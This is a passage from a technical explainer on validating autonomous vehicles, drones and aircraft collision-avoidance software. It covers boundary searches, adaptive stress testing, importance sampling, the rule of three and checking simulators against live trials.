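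The search's advantage over an even spread of runs shrinks as the vehicle's position error grows. Suppose testers move a no-go area across 200 metres of seabed, and the position error has a standard deviation of 5 metres. The chance of success lies between 10% and 90% only in a strip about 13 metres wide. A search that puts every run in that strip samples it about 16 times as densely as an even spread would. If the standard deviation grows to 50 metres, the strip widens to 128 metres and the search can sample it at most 1.6 times as densely. Noise also misdirects the search, which targets places where results disagree. A scenario with a roughly even chance of success keeps producing disagreement long after the testers know its odds.

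Mullins and colleagues found clearer boundaries by grouping the runs on continuous measures. A vehicle that plans to pass close to a no-go area may drift five metres into it on one run and stay five metres outside on the next. These runs get opposite pass/fail scores, but their distances differ by only ten metres. If the vehicle decides to return home early, it might miss its last waypoint by several hundred metres. Grouping by distance therefore separates runs in which the software made different decisions and keeps together runs that differ only by drift.

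In the simulation, the boundaries based on pass/fail scores spread as drift increased, until they filled the whole test space. The boundaries based on continuous measures, the distances to the waypoint and the recovery point, stayed in place even when the vehicle drifted so much that it consistently missed its target. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish the two sides of each kind of boundary. With pass/fail scores, its error rose until it did no better than guessing, while with continuous measures its error stayed constant. In one pair of runs found with pass/fail scores, the vehicle behaved the same way both times, and the only difference was that it touched a no-go area in one of them. In a pair found with continuous measures, the vehicle began its return at different times.

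The boundaries are stable for the decision software, but the vehicle as a whole still becomes more dangerous as drift increases. Testers need the pass/fail results to see that danger and the continuous results to see that better navigation would probably help more than a new planner. Experts still have to decide which measures matter, but the extra analysis takes little time. By splitting the groups level by level down the score tree, the software could process 66 measures in about 20 seconds, compared with about two hours for the original method.

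### Boundary searches in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied the same cycle of simulating, updating a model and choosing the next scenario to other machines, often with a different goal. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty for every untested scenario, to search for the most critical driving scenarios rather than trace a whole boundary.

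*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) does something similar for drones. Its surrogate predicts how close a drone will come to the nearest obstacle, so the slow, detailed simulator runs only the scenarios that look dangerous. With this method, 42% of tests proved critical, compared with about 10% with a constrained random generator. The predictions transferred poorly to missions with differently shaped flight paths, so a team that changes the route may need to retrain the surrogate.

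Other methods trace the boundary itself. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) uses a classifier to estimate the boundary, then searches along it, keeping new samples close. A single parameter sets how far from the estimated boundary samples can be, so testers can explore widely while the estimate is crude and narrow the search later. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) compares boundary sampling with random sampling for correcting a learned map of which starting states lead to a given region. Both needed a similar number of samples, but the map based on boundary samples tended to wrongly include fewer states and wrongly exclude fewer states.

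Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, applied a simpler two-stage search to robot arms that pick up and place objects. The first stage spread 20,000 simulated attempts over the test space, half with each of two arms. The second made 10,000 more attempts with one of the arms, in ranges where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Kim placed the boundary where success is 50% likely and fitted a formula for it:

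μ* = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

Here m is the object's mass in kilograms and μ* is the friction coefficient at which the arm succeeds half the time. μ* is 0.56 for a half-kilogram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. For a two-kilogram object, the formula gives 2.59, more than twice the highest friction tested, so the arm would usually fail.

The evidence for the second stage is weak. Kim's risk model improved slightly, from 0.754 to 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, but it had more runs to learn from, and Kim did not compare the result with 10,000 additional runs spread evenly. The search also chose its ranges one condition at a time. If, at a certain friction, light objects nearly always succeed and heavy ones nearly always fail, the average success rate is about 50%, even though few of the individual outcomes are in doubt. Kim works for the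 company behind the tool.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, split each boundary into the point where a driving system stops attempting a manoeuvre and the point where it can no longer complete it without contact. In one set of simulated tests, the researchers narrowed the gap between two parked cars in twelve steps from 3.64 metres to zero. A system called TFv6 attempted gaps wider than about 2.82 metres and passed without contact from about 2.84 metres, so it attempted few gaps that it could not clear. BridgeDrive and SimLingo attempted every gap, including the closed one, and BridgeDrive pushed a parked car up to 55 metres. The usual driving score hid this difference. At the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2 points, while the systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because the score rewards progress along the route.

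These limits did not carry over from one kind of obstacle to another. SimLingo needed 3.38 metres between the parked cars, more than any other system, but only 2.44 metres between a vending machine and street barriers, less than any other. Further training can also fix one failure and introduce another. A warehouse robot stopped at all 15 blocked gaps but got through only 11 of 35 passable ones. After more training, it got through all 35 passable gaps but drove into the obstacles at all 15 blocked ones. Bulat and colleagues worked only in simulation and ran each system three times per driving scenario, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

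### Whether passing a hard test covers the easier ones

Testers who have found a boundary want to infer that the machine works everywhere on the safe side of it. If the underwater vehicle can handle a current of two knots, they would expect it to handle one. This inference would save a lot of testing, and engineers use it to get from a few results at the edge to a safe envelope, a region where they expect the machine to work.

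Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if passing a hard test implies that it will pass every easier one, and they argue that driving systems often are not rational. They count one test as easier than another with the same road layout if every manoeuvre that is safe in the harder test is also safe in the easier one. For example, a larger gap in traffic makes a test easier, because a car that can cross safely in front of a vehicle 30 metres away can do the same when the vehicle is 40 metres away.

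Like CCTest, they work out the hardest test that a car could still pass. They cite a manual analysis of 192 simulated accidents produced by the test generator AV-Fuzzer, in which other vehicles were at fault in 151. Suppose a car needs two seconds to reach a junction at full acceleration and arrives at 8 metres per second. If a vehicle is approaching on the main road at 14 metres per second, the car can go first only if that vehicle is at least 2 × 14 = 28 metres away. If another vehicle is standing still beyond the junction and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it also needs 8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop. The hardest fair test therefore has gaps of 28 and 8 metres. A rational autopilot that passes it will also pass with gaps of 35 and 12 metres.

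Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots in simulated merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. All eight sometimes misjudged whether they had time to go first. At intersections with yield signs, Transfuser did so in 71.5% of test cases. Failures like these occur near the limit, where a boundary search concentrates its tests. But five of the eight autopilots also behaved irrationally, either failing an easier case or refusing to go in it, despite passing a harder one.

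| Autopilot | Design | Unsafe in an easier case | Too cautious in an easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | separate modules | 3.9% of lane changes | 12.7% of merges |
| InterFuser | end-to-end AI | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes | none |
| MILE | end-to-end AI | 7.3% at traffic lights | none |
| Transfuser | end-to-end AI | 4.2% of merges | none |
| LMDrive | end-to-end AI | 4.9% of merges | none |
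| Autoware, Carla, LGSVL | separate modules | none | none |

The percentages are shares of test cases chosen to explore the systems' limits, so they do not measure how often the systems would fail in ordinary traffic. A rational autopilot can still drive badly. Autoware never completed a lane change from any of its four starting positions, and LGSVL failed on safety at traffic lights from all four of its starting positions. Still, all four end-to-end systems were irrational, while only one of the four modular systems was. Li and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how designers could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system.

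The driving systems that Bulat and colleagues tested were similarly inconsistent. When a vending machine and two bins stood at the roadside, TFv6 did not pass them in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing stuck out into its lane. It passed cleanly in every run only when the objects stuck out furthest. TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo also collided when turning across both short and long gaps in oncoming traffic. In one set of these tests, the estimated boundary for TFv6 was a gap of 2.87 seconds, but the uncertainty ran from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, most of the range tested.

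The obstacle example from Johns Hopkins shows that reducing the available room does not always increase the danger. Closing the channel completely made the vehicle safer because it no longer had a route through it to try.

A second assumption behind safe envelopes is that a machine that passes a test would also pass if the test started partway through. Li and colleagues call this *determinacy*. In one simulated crossing, the Carla autopilot started 11.05 metres from the conflict point at 5 metres per second and got across safely. After 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the approaching vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test from exactly those conditions, the autopilot accelerated more slowly and the vehicles collided.

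None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it began braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it began at 30 and had already slowed to 27.5. A successful stop from the higher speed therefore does not show that the car can stop in time from the lower one.

For a system without these properties, results at the boundary do not establish a safe envelope. Testers can report the boundary, but they also have to test inside it, at settings that look easy. If hidden failures took up 4% of the supposedly safe region, 75 scenarios drawn at random from that region would have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one. RAPT gives some protection because it favors distant scenarios, which sends a few runs into quiet areas. But the surrogate predicts little variance where all the nearby runs have passed, so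 an adaptive search puts few runs in the supposedly safe region. Testers therefore need to reserve some runs for random checks there, and repeat those checks after each software update. Anyone who teaches operators the machine's limits needs the results of these checks as well as the boundary.

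## Searching for likely failures and estimating how often they occur

Testers who have traced a performance boundary know where a machine starts to fail, but not how likely it is to meet those conditions. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) separate three tasks: finding any failure at all, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Each task needs its own method, and it is easy to mistake one result for another.

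The medicine drone shows the difference. Suppose it passes six metres from a crane and gusts can hit it during three successive seconds. In each second, the air is calm with probability 0.90, a moderate gust comes with probability 0.09 and a strong one with probability 0.01. Even with its controller resisting the wind, a moderate gust carries the drone two metres towards the crane and a strong one four metres. The drone crashes if the gusts carry it a total of six metres or more.

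| Gusts in the three seconds | Possible orders | Probability of each order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong, one moderate, one calm | 6 | 0.00081 | 0.00486 |
| Three moderate | 1 | 0.000729 | 0.000729 |
| Two strong, one calm | 3 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 |
| One strong, two moderate | 3 | 0.000081 | 0.000243 |
| Two strong, one moderate | 3 | 0.000009 | 0.000027 |
| Three strong | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

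A run with three strong gusts shows that the drone can crash, but it would happen only once in a million passes, and an engineer who saw only that run might decide to leave the drone as it is. The most likely crash sequence has a strong gust, a moderate gust and a calm second in a particular order, and it happens about once in 1,235 passes. The probabilities of all 17 crash sequences add up to a crash rate of 0.0061, or about once in 163 passes, which is more than seven times the probability of the most likely sequence.

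### Adaptive stress testing

A real simulation has far too many sequences to list. Adaptive stress testing searches them automatically for the most probable one that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method for any simulator that moves forward in steps. At step t the simulation is in a state sₜ, and a disturbance xₜ occurs, such as a gust, a sensor error or another vehicle's manoeuvre. The testers supply p(xₜ | sₜ), the probability of that disturbance in that state, from data or expert judgement. The search then looks for the disturbances that maximise

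p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₜ | sₜ)

over all the paths that end in failure.

A program, the adversary, learns to choose the disturbances by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It receives:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance it chooses;
- a fixed reward R if the run ends in failure;
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

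Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing path with the highest total is also the most probable failing path. A near miss scores better than a wide one, so the adversary can learn from the miss distance before it has caused a crash.

In the drone example, the natural logarithms of the probabilities are −0.11 for a calm second, −2.41 for a moderate gust and −4.61 for a strong one. The most likely crash therefore scores −7.12 before any reward for failing. A pass with no gusts scores −6.32, made up of −0.32 for three calm seconds and −6 for missing the crane by six metres. If the failure reward R were zero, the calm pass would score higher and the search would return a flight without a crash. With R set to 100, the most likely crash scores 92.9, three moderate gusts 92.8 and three strong gusts 86.2, while a calm pass still scores −6.32.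 This is why Lee and colleagues ask for a large enough gap between the failure reward and the miss penalty.

The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences of disturbances tried so far as a branching tree. Each new run chooses branches by their score, plus a bonus for those rarely tried. When a run reaches an unexplored point, it finishes with random disturbances, and its total reward updates the score of every branch it followed. Later runs therefore concentrate on promising sequences without abandoning the rest.

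Lee and colleagues tested a compiled program whose internal state they could neither read nor set, so they controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. Starting the generator from the same number, called a seed, always produces the same events. The adversary can therefore choose seeds instead of gusts and return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) recommends seeds for the same aircraft problem because the simulator, which models sensors, aircraft and pilots, is too complicated to control piece by piece.

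### Near-collisions between aircraft

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, a system that monitors nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the older TCAS system, and the standards body RTCA accepted it in September 2018. Lee and colleagues counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

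The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. A statistical model built from radar records of US airspace supplied the probabilities. Simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X, responding to the first instruction after five seconds and to later ones after three. The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each, and found near-collisions in 18. They also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. When they compared methods on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

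In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the first instruction and the pilot's response. By the time the pilot began to climb as instructed, he was below the other aircraft and climbing towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but the reversal came too late because of the pilot's delay. The aircraft were also turning towards each other. Most of the near-collisions had several causes like these.

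The three-aircraft searches found a design fault. Aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In rare encounters, all three received conflicting messages and flew at the same vertical speed, so they gained no separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

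Lee and colleagues also ran the two systems side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other did not. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. In some of the 28, ACAS X had alerted the pilots later than TCAS. ACAS X avoids unnecessary alerts partly by alerting late, so an engineer can't simply make it alert earlier.

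The 18 near-collisions do not mean that ACAS X fails in 18% of encounters, because the adversary was steering the pilots towards trouble. Lee and colleagues cite ordinary simulations of nearly six million encounters, in which a later prototype had a near-collision probability of 0.017%. Testers also cannot count the other 82 encounters as safe, because a search that finds no failure may have missed one.

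In the search, the altitude-crossing encounter had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This value can be used to compare paths under the same model, but it is not the probability that the encounter will happen, because densities depend on the units of measurement and change with every added step.

### Collisions between ships

Sitorus and colleagues adapted the method to a simulated ship that has to avoid two others. Its collision-avoidance software is deliberately simple and can respond to only one ship at a time. It picks the ship that poses the greatest risk, cuts the throttle to half and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. The adversary steers both of the other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints, with a turn of at most 30 degrees at each one. Neither of these ships takes action to avoid a collision.

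The researchers compared three learning algorithms by using each one to train an adversary five times on 100 traffic cases. Each run lasted ten million steps and took an average of five to seven days. They then counted the cases in which the adversary could make the ship collide.

| Learning algorithm | Average | Range over five training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO, which keeps a memory of earlier observations | 66.8% | 64% to 69% |
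| PPO, without that memory | 65.2% | 58% to 71% |
| SAC, without that memory | 51.8% | 43% to 57% |

The main innovation was giving the adversary a memory, because the simulator hides part of its state and the adversary might need to infer it from past events. But the first two averages differ by only 1.6 points, well within the scatter of the runs, so the experiment does not establish that memory produces more collisions. Memory may still make training more consistent. The researchers did not compare any of the three with ships that choose waypoints at random, so it is unclear how much the learning contributes.

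The reward also departs from the original method by favouring small changes of direction and courses that lead to interception, without a probability model fitted to how ships move. The resulting collisions involve fairly smooth tracks, but nobody knows whether they are the most likely. In some traffic cases no collision was possible, because the other ships were too slow or too far away to reach the ship under test.

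The most useful result for testers came from changing the avoidance software. When Sitorus and colleagues made it turn to port instead of starboard, the share of cases in which an adversary caused collisions fell from 68% to 19%. The adversary had learned to exploit a ship that turns to starboard, so the drop did not necessarily mean that the new version was safer. After training for ten million more steps with both versions, the adversary caused collisions in 55% of cases with either one. A company that reused an old adversary to check a software update could see collisions fall by almost three quarters and wrongly conclude that the update had made the ship safer.

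### Impossible scenarios and unavoidable collisions

A search can return any event its model allows, including ones that would hardly ever happen. In some of the aircraft encounters, one pilot suddenly accelerated vertically towards another aircraft just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider this even rarer than their model predicts, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives instructions, and the simulator did not include those warnings. In another encounter, the researchers could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. Engineers who redesigned the system around such cases might add alerts that distract pilots in ordinary traffic.

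Other scenarios are possible but leave the system under test no way out. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, wrote rules to separate these from real faults in automated driving. Like CCTest, the method that calculates the hardest situation a car could still handle, the rules rest on braking distance. When one car follows another in the same lane, the safe gap in metres is

(v_f² − v_l²) ÷ (2 × 5) + 0.2 v_f + 5

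where v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l that of the leading car, in metres per second. The formula assumes that both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, that the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds and that five metres should remain at the end. If the follower travels at 25 metres per second and the leader at 20, the safe gap is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres.

If the adversary's car moves into the lane at those speeds and the automated car hits it, the researchers discard the crash when the gap was 20 metres but count it as a failure of the automated car when the gap was 40 metres. They also discard crashes in which the adversary brakes too close in front of the automated car or accelerates into the back of it.

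The adversary earns 30 points for a valid failure and a penalty for an invalid one. After the adversary is trained, a genetic algorithm varies the starting positions, lanes and speeds, keeping and recombining the best candidates over many rounds. It replays the adversary's recorded actions while the automated car responds anew. In tests on two driving controllers, with 4,000 runs for each method, this combination found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone.

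The choice of reward mattered even without the second stage. An older adversary that earned points for every crash found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed all its actions in advance and so could not react to the other car. An adversary rewarded for every crash can easily raise its score by cutting in at the last moment, which wastes runs on crashes that aren't valid failures.

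Which crashes count depends on the numbers used in the rules. On a wet road where both cars can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the safe gap in the example grows to 47.5 metres, and the crash after a 40-metre cut-in would no longer count. The rules also exclude a crash if the adversary made an unsafe move at any time before it, even if the automated car had recovered and then made its own mistake. Humeniuk and colleagues tested only two vehicles at a time in a two-dimensional simulator. A crash that no driver could have avoided may still matter to an army, because an enemy will not keep a safe distance.

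### Many copies of one fault

Once an adversary has found a way to cause a crash, it can keep collecting the reward by repeating it with small variations. The 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed came from ten of the 2,700 starting situations, partly because the researchers kept the ten best paths from each. In the driving tests, Humeniuk and colleagues removed near-duplicates and still had about 200 failures for each controller. They then described each crash as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and used software to group similar sequences. This left about 12 patterns per controller, a more useful number than 200 for an engineer planning repairs. In one pattern, the automated car did not brake for a slowing vehicle ahead, and in another it changed lanes into a car beside it.

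Grouping failures afterwards does not recover the test runs spent on copies, which is a serious waste when each run uses a real robot. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore try to avoid copies while choosing the tests. They pair the target, which is the system being evaluated, with a cheaper proxy such as a simulator. In each round, the software selects scenarios unlike those already tested on the target. It keeps those likely to make the target fail, sorts them into groups and tests one from each group.

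To predict failures, the software corrects the target's expected result with results from the proxy. Suppose the target is a four-legged robot and a failure is an average speed error above 0.7. A model trained on earlier tests of the robot predicts an average error of 0.60 for a few scenarios close to the one under consideration. The simulator gives an average error of 0.50 for the same few scenarios, but 0.70 for a larger set from the same neighbourhood. The first few were apparently easier than usual, so the software raises the prediction by a fraction β of the difference. If β is 0.8, the corrected prediction is

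0.60 + 0.8 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.76

and the scenario becomes a candidate for a test on the robot. The value of β depends on how closely the proxy's results follow those predicted for the target. If they are unrelated, β is zero and the simulator has no influence. In one set of driving tests the correlation was about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred, and the proxy helped little. In a test of how well software detects vehicles in road images, where it was about 0.5, the benefit was clearer.

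With 30 tests of the four-legged robot, ten of them random, about 60% of the tests chosen by this method produced errors above 0.7, compared with 50% for an existing method, BAMS. For errors above 1.0, the figures were 20% and zero. Parashar and colleagues ran each method only twice, so the first difference could easily be due to chance. The second is more interesting because BAMS found failures just above the threshold but missed the severe ones.

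The vehicle-detection test shows why the number of failures alone is a poor way to judge a search. When the researchers removed both steps that promote variety, the share of tests that exposed a failure rose from 24% to 32%. But the spread of the failures fell from 0.78 to 0.48 on the researchers' scale, and the share of severe ones fell from 3% to 1%. The measure of variety is also imperfect because it uses the distance between scenario descriptions, so two crashes in very different weather count as far apart even if the same line of code caused both.

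### What a clean record proves

None of these searches gives a failure rate, because they all favor dangerous scenarios. To estimate a rate directly, testers have to sample scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they would occur in service.

Suppose the drone has the same probability p of crashing on every delivery, independently of the others. The chance of n deliveries without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

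(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such test programmes would end without a failure.

The hospital needs about 30,000 deliveries without a crash to show that the drone crashes on fewer than 1 in 10,000, which takes more than four years at 20 deliveries a day. If one crash occurs among the 30,000, the hospital can only show that the rate is below about 1.6 in 10,000. It then needs roughly 47,000 deliveries in total, with no second crash, to get back to 1 in 10,000. The one-in-a-million standard that armed forces apply to explosives would require three million trials without a failure. The same rule, dividing 3 by the highest acceptable failure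 rate, gives the 75 random checks inside a supposedly safe region, since 3 ÷ 0.04 = 75.

Counting trials can overstate the evidence. If engineers simulate 30,000 flights using weather records from only 300 afternoons, and the weather largely decides the outcome, the evidence is closer to that of 300 trials than 30,000. The bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 100. Deliveries made in summer do not establish a failure rate for winter, and a major software update may make the earlier record irrelevant.

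### Importance sampling

In simulation, testers can reach a rare event with far fewer runs. They draw dangerous disturbances more often than they occur in reality, then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of a scenario x and q(x) the probability with which the testers draw it, the estimated failure rate from N runs is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

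In the gust example, the testers could make calm air, moderate gusts and strong gusts equally likely. All 27 sequences are then equally likely, and 17 of them end in a crash, so the drone crashes in 63% of the runs. A strong gust followed by a moderate one and a calm second has a probability of 0.00081 in reality and 1/27 in the simulation, so the testers count that crash as 0.022 of a crash, the ratio of the two probabilities. The average over all runs, with safe runs counted as zero, approaches the true crash rate of 0.0061. Reaching a typical error of 10% takes about 220 runs, compared with about 16,000 at the real frequencies.

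The saving grows as failures become rarer. Suppose the total push of the wind follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the drone hits the crane when the push is more than 4 standard deviations above its average. The probability of a crash is then 0.0000317, or about 1 in 31,600. With plain sampling, the typical relative error is close to 1 ÷ √(Np), where N is the number of samples and p is the probability of a crash. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes, which takes about 3.2 million samples.

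If the testers draw from a normal distribution centred at 4 instead, half the samples end in a crash. The weight of a sample is

p(x)/q(x) = e^(−x²/2) ÷ e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8−4x)

which is 0.000335 for a push of 4 and 0.0000061 for a push of 5. To find how many samples they need, the testers compare the average squared weight of the crashes with the square of the true probability. The first is e¹⁶ times the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 8, or 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. The second is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹. The ratio is 5.51, and the squared relative error is (5.51 − 1)/N. Setting this to 0.1² gives N ≈ 450, about one seven-thousandth of the number that plain sampling needs.

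### How the estimate goes wrong

A badly chosen q can remove the advantage without any visible sign. If the testers centre the distribution at 8, only about one sample in 760 has a push between 4 and 5, the range that accounts for 99% of real crashes. Almost every run ends in a crash, so the test looks even more efficient. With 450 samples, there is a 55% chance that none fall between 4 and 5. If none do, the estimate is on average about 110 times too low. Getting the typical error down to 10% would take 1.1 million samples.

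The testers may also overlook a whole kind of failure. Suppose there is a wall on the other side of the drone, and a push below −4 drives the drone into it. This doubles the true crash rate. Samples centred at 4 practically never reach −4, so the estimate settles at half the true rate, and repeating the experiment gives the same answer. If the testers know about the wall, they can draw half their samples around 4 and half around −4, and about 450 samples are again enough. Engineers can use failures from adaptive stress testing to decide where to centre their samples, but if the search keeps finding copies of one fault, the estimated rate will again be too low. Drawing some samples at their real frequencies offers partial protection. If a tenth of the samples come from p, no weight can exceed 10, though the samples may still miss a rare failure.

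Long sequences are even harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. If the average squared weight at each step is 1.1, where 1 would mean no distortion, then the average squared weight of a 50-step aircraft encounter is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A few runs may then dominate the estimate.

Even a perfect choice of q gives only the failure rate under p, which may not match real conditions. If the wind's true standard deviation is 10% larger than the testers assumed, the chance of hitting the crane is 0.000138, more than four times their estimate. Taking more samples would make their estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Errors in the simulator's physics can distort the rate in the same way.

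The ACAS X results show how much an estimated failure rate depends on the assumed conditions. Lee and colleagues cite simulations that tested the same version of the software on three sets of encounters. The probability of a near-collision was 0.017% in the first set, 0.036% in the second and 1.9% in the third, which is more than a hundred times the first. All three figures can be correct, but each applies only to its own mix of encounters.

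Testers who are unsure of p can repeat the estimate with several plausible versions and report the range. If wind records show only that the standard deviation is within 10% of the assumed value, the drone's crash rate lies between about 1 in 230,000 and 1 in 7,200. Better wind records would then reduce the uncertainty far more than additional simulation.

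## Moving from simulation to live trials

A simulator gives the failure rate of a simulated drone, but the hospital wants to know the real drone's rate. Live flights are slow and expensive, and 20 of them without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 14%. The Department of Defense describes this as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Methods can cover huge numbers of situations only by simplifying them, and the most accurate tests can cover very few.

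The department recommends alternating between simulation and live trials. Testers run large batches of simulations, choose the scenarios where a live run would teach them the most, and try those on real equipment. If the live results match the simulated ones, they add another part of the system or a harder setting and start again.

### What each stage adds

On its way to regular service, the medicine drone could go through seven stages in which real parts gradually replace simulated ones.

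| Stage | What is real | What it adds | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulation | Flight software | Very large numbers of scenarios | Effects missing from the models |
| Hardware in the loop | Software and onboard computer | Whether decisions come in time | How real sensors and motors behave |
| Operator in the loop | The same, plus an operator at simulated controls | How a person works with the drone | How that person acts when a crash would be real |
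| Surrogate platform | Software on a cheaper aircraft | Real wind, glare and vibration | How the final drone handles |
| Live, virtual and constructive | Final drone, with some simulated hazards | Dangerous encounters without the danger | Hazards that the simulated objects misrepresent |
| Live developmental test | Drone and hazards, on a closed site | A check without simulated objects | Situations the team did not plan |
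| Operational test | Drone, ordinary users and mission | Whether the staff can do their job with it | Rare failures, because there are few runs |

Some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so speeding up the simulation makes the results less realistic.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real equipment, often the vehicle's own computer, to a simulated world. It can reveal delays that don't appear when the software runs only on a desktop computer. For example, a desktop might recognise a crane in 0.05 seconds while a drone's computer takes 0.5. At 12 metres per second, the drone would travel 6 metres before it started braking, instead of the 0.6 metres simulated on the desktop.

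A surrogate platform is a stand-in for the final vehicle. For an uncrewed fighter, the Department of Defense suggests starting with simulated flight, then moving to a small uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, and then to the X-62A VISTA, a more complex aircraft that can stand in for a fighter. The hospital might install its software on an old photography drone. But if that drone is lighter and brakes faster, its safe pass by the crane is weak evidence that the loaded medicine drone would also pass safely. A small surrogate may also lack room for the final vehicle's computer.

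Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real machines with two kinds of simulated ones. People operate the virtual machines, while software controls the constructive ones. For example, a real drone might fly over an empty field while its software receives images of a crane that isn't there. A pilot at a desk steers a virtual helicopter towards the drone, and a program controls three constructive helicopters. The drone can then fail to avoid the crane without hitting anything. The simulated objects have to appear in the right place, and delays can shift them. If the drone is flying at 12 metres per second and its position reaches the simulator 0.1 seconds late, the crane appears 1.2 metres from where it should be.

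Mixed tests also connect simulators to real machines and networks, so a command meant for a simulated aircraft could reach a real one. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations of AI agents reached real organisations, so testers should check isolation before they rely on it.

The names of these stages don't specify which parts of a test were real. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each experiment by six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the vehicle's estimate of its position, its physical motion, and the computer with its driving software. For example, flying a real drone that gets its position from cameras on a hangar wall doesn't show that it can navigate by satellite.

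### Checking a simulator against reality

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues distinguish two ways it misleads testers. If the simulation is easier than reality, failures that would happen in service never appear, which gives testers false confidence. A simulation that is too hard produces false alarms, and engineers spend time repairing faults that exist only in the simulator.

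To check the simulator, the hospital's engineers first choose a scenario near the performance boundary. In it, the drone flies past the crane in a strong crosswind and has to stay at least four metres away. The engineers run the scenario 1,000 times in simulation and fly it 20 times for real.

| Closest distance to the crane | Simulation | Live flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.0 metres | 6.1 metres |
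| Standard deviation | 0.5 metres | 1.2 metres |
| Estimated share of passes closer than four metres | 0.003% | 4% |

The last row assumes that the distances follow a bell curve. The averages agree closely, so engineers who compared only those would accept the simulator. The Department of Defense recommends comparing variability too, and the distances vary more than twice as much in the live flights as in the simulated ones. This makes a pass that is too close more than a thousand times as likely as the simulator predicts.

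After twenty flights, the 95% confidence interval for the live standard deviation runs from about 0.9 to 1.8 metres. This is enough to show that the simulator is wrong, but too wide to measure the risk precisely. If the average stays at 6.1 metres, a standard deviation in that range would mean that between 1% and 12% of passes are too close.

The engineers then look for the cause. If the flight logs show that the wind at the site comes in short gusts, but the simulator uses a steady wind, they can record the gusts and add them to the simulator. A simulator adjusted to match 20 flights will probably match those flights, so a fairer check is to use it to predict the results of new flights, perhaps with a heavier load, before anyone flies them.

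If the predictions hold, the engineers rerun the large batches, because the earlier runs used the wrong wind. The performance boundary may have moved, in which case they would also choose different scenarios for the next live flights.

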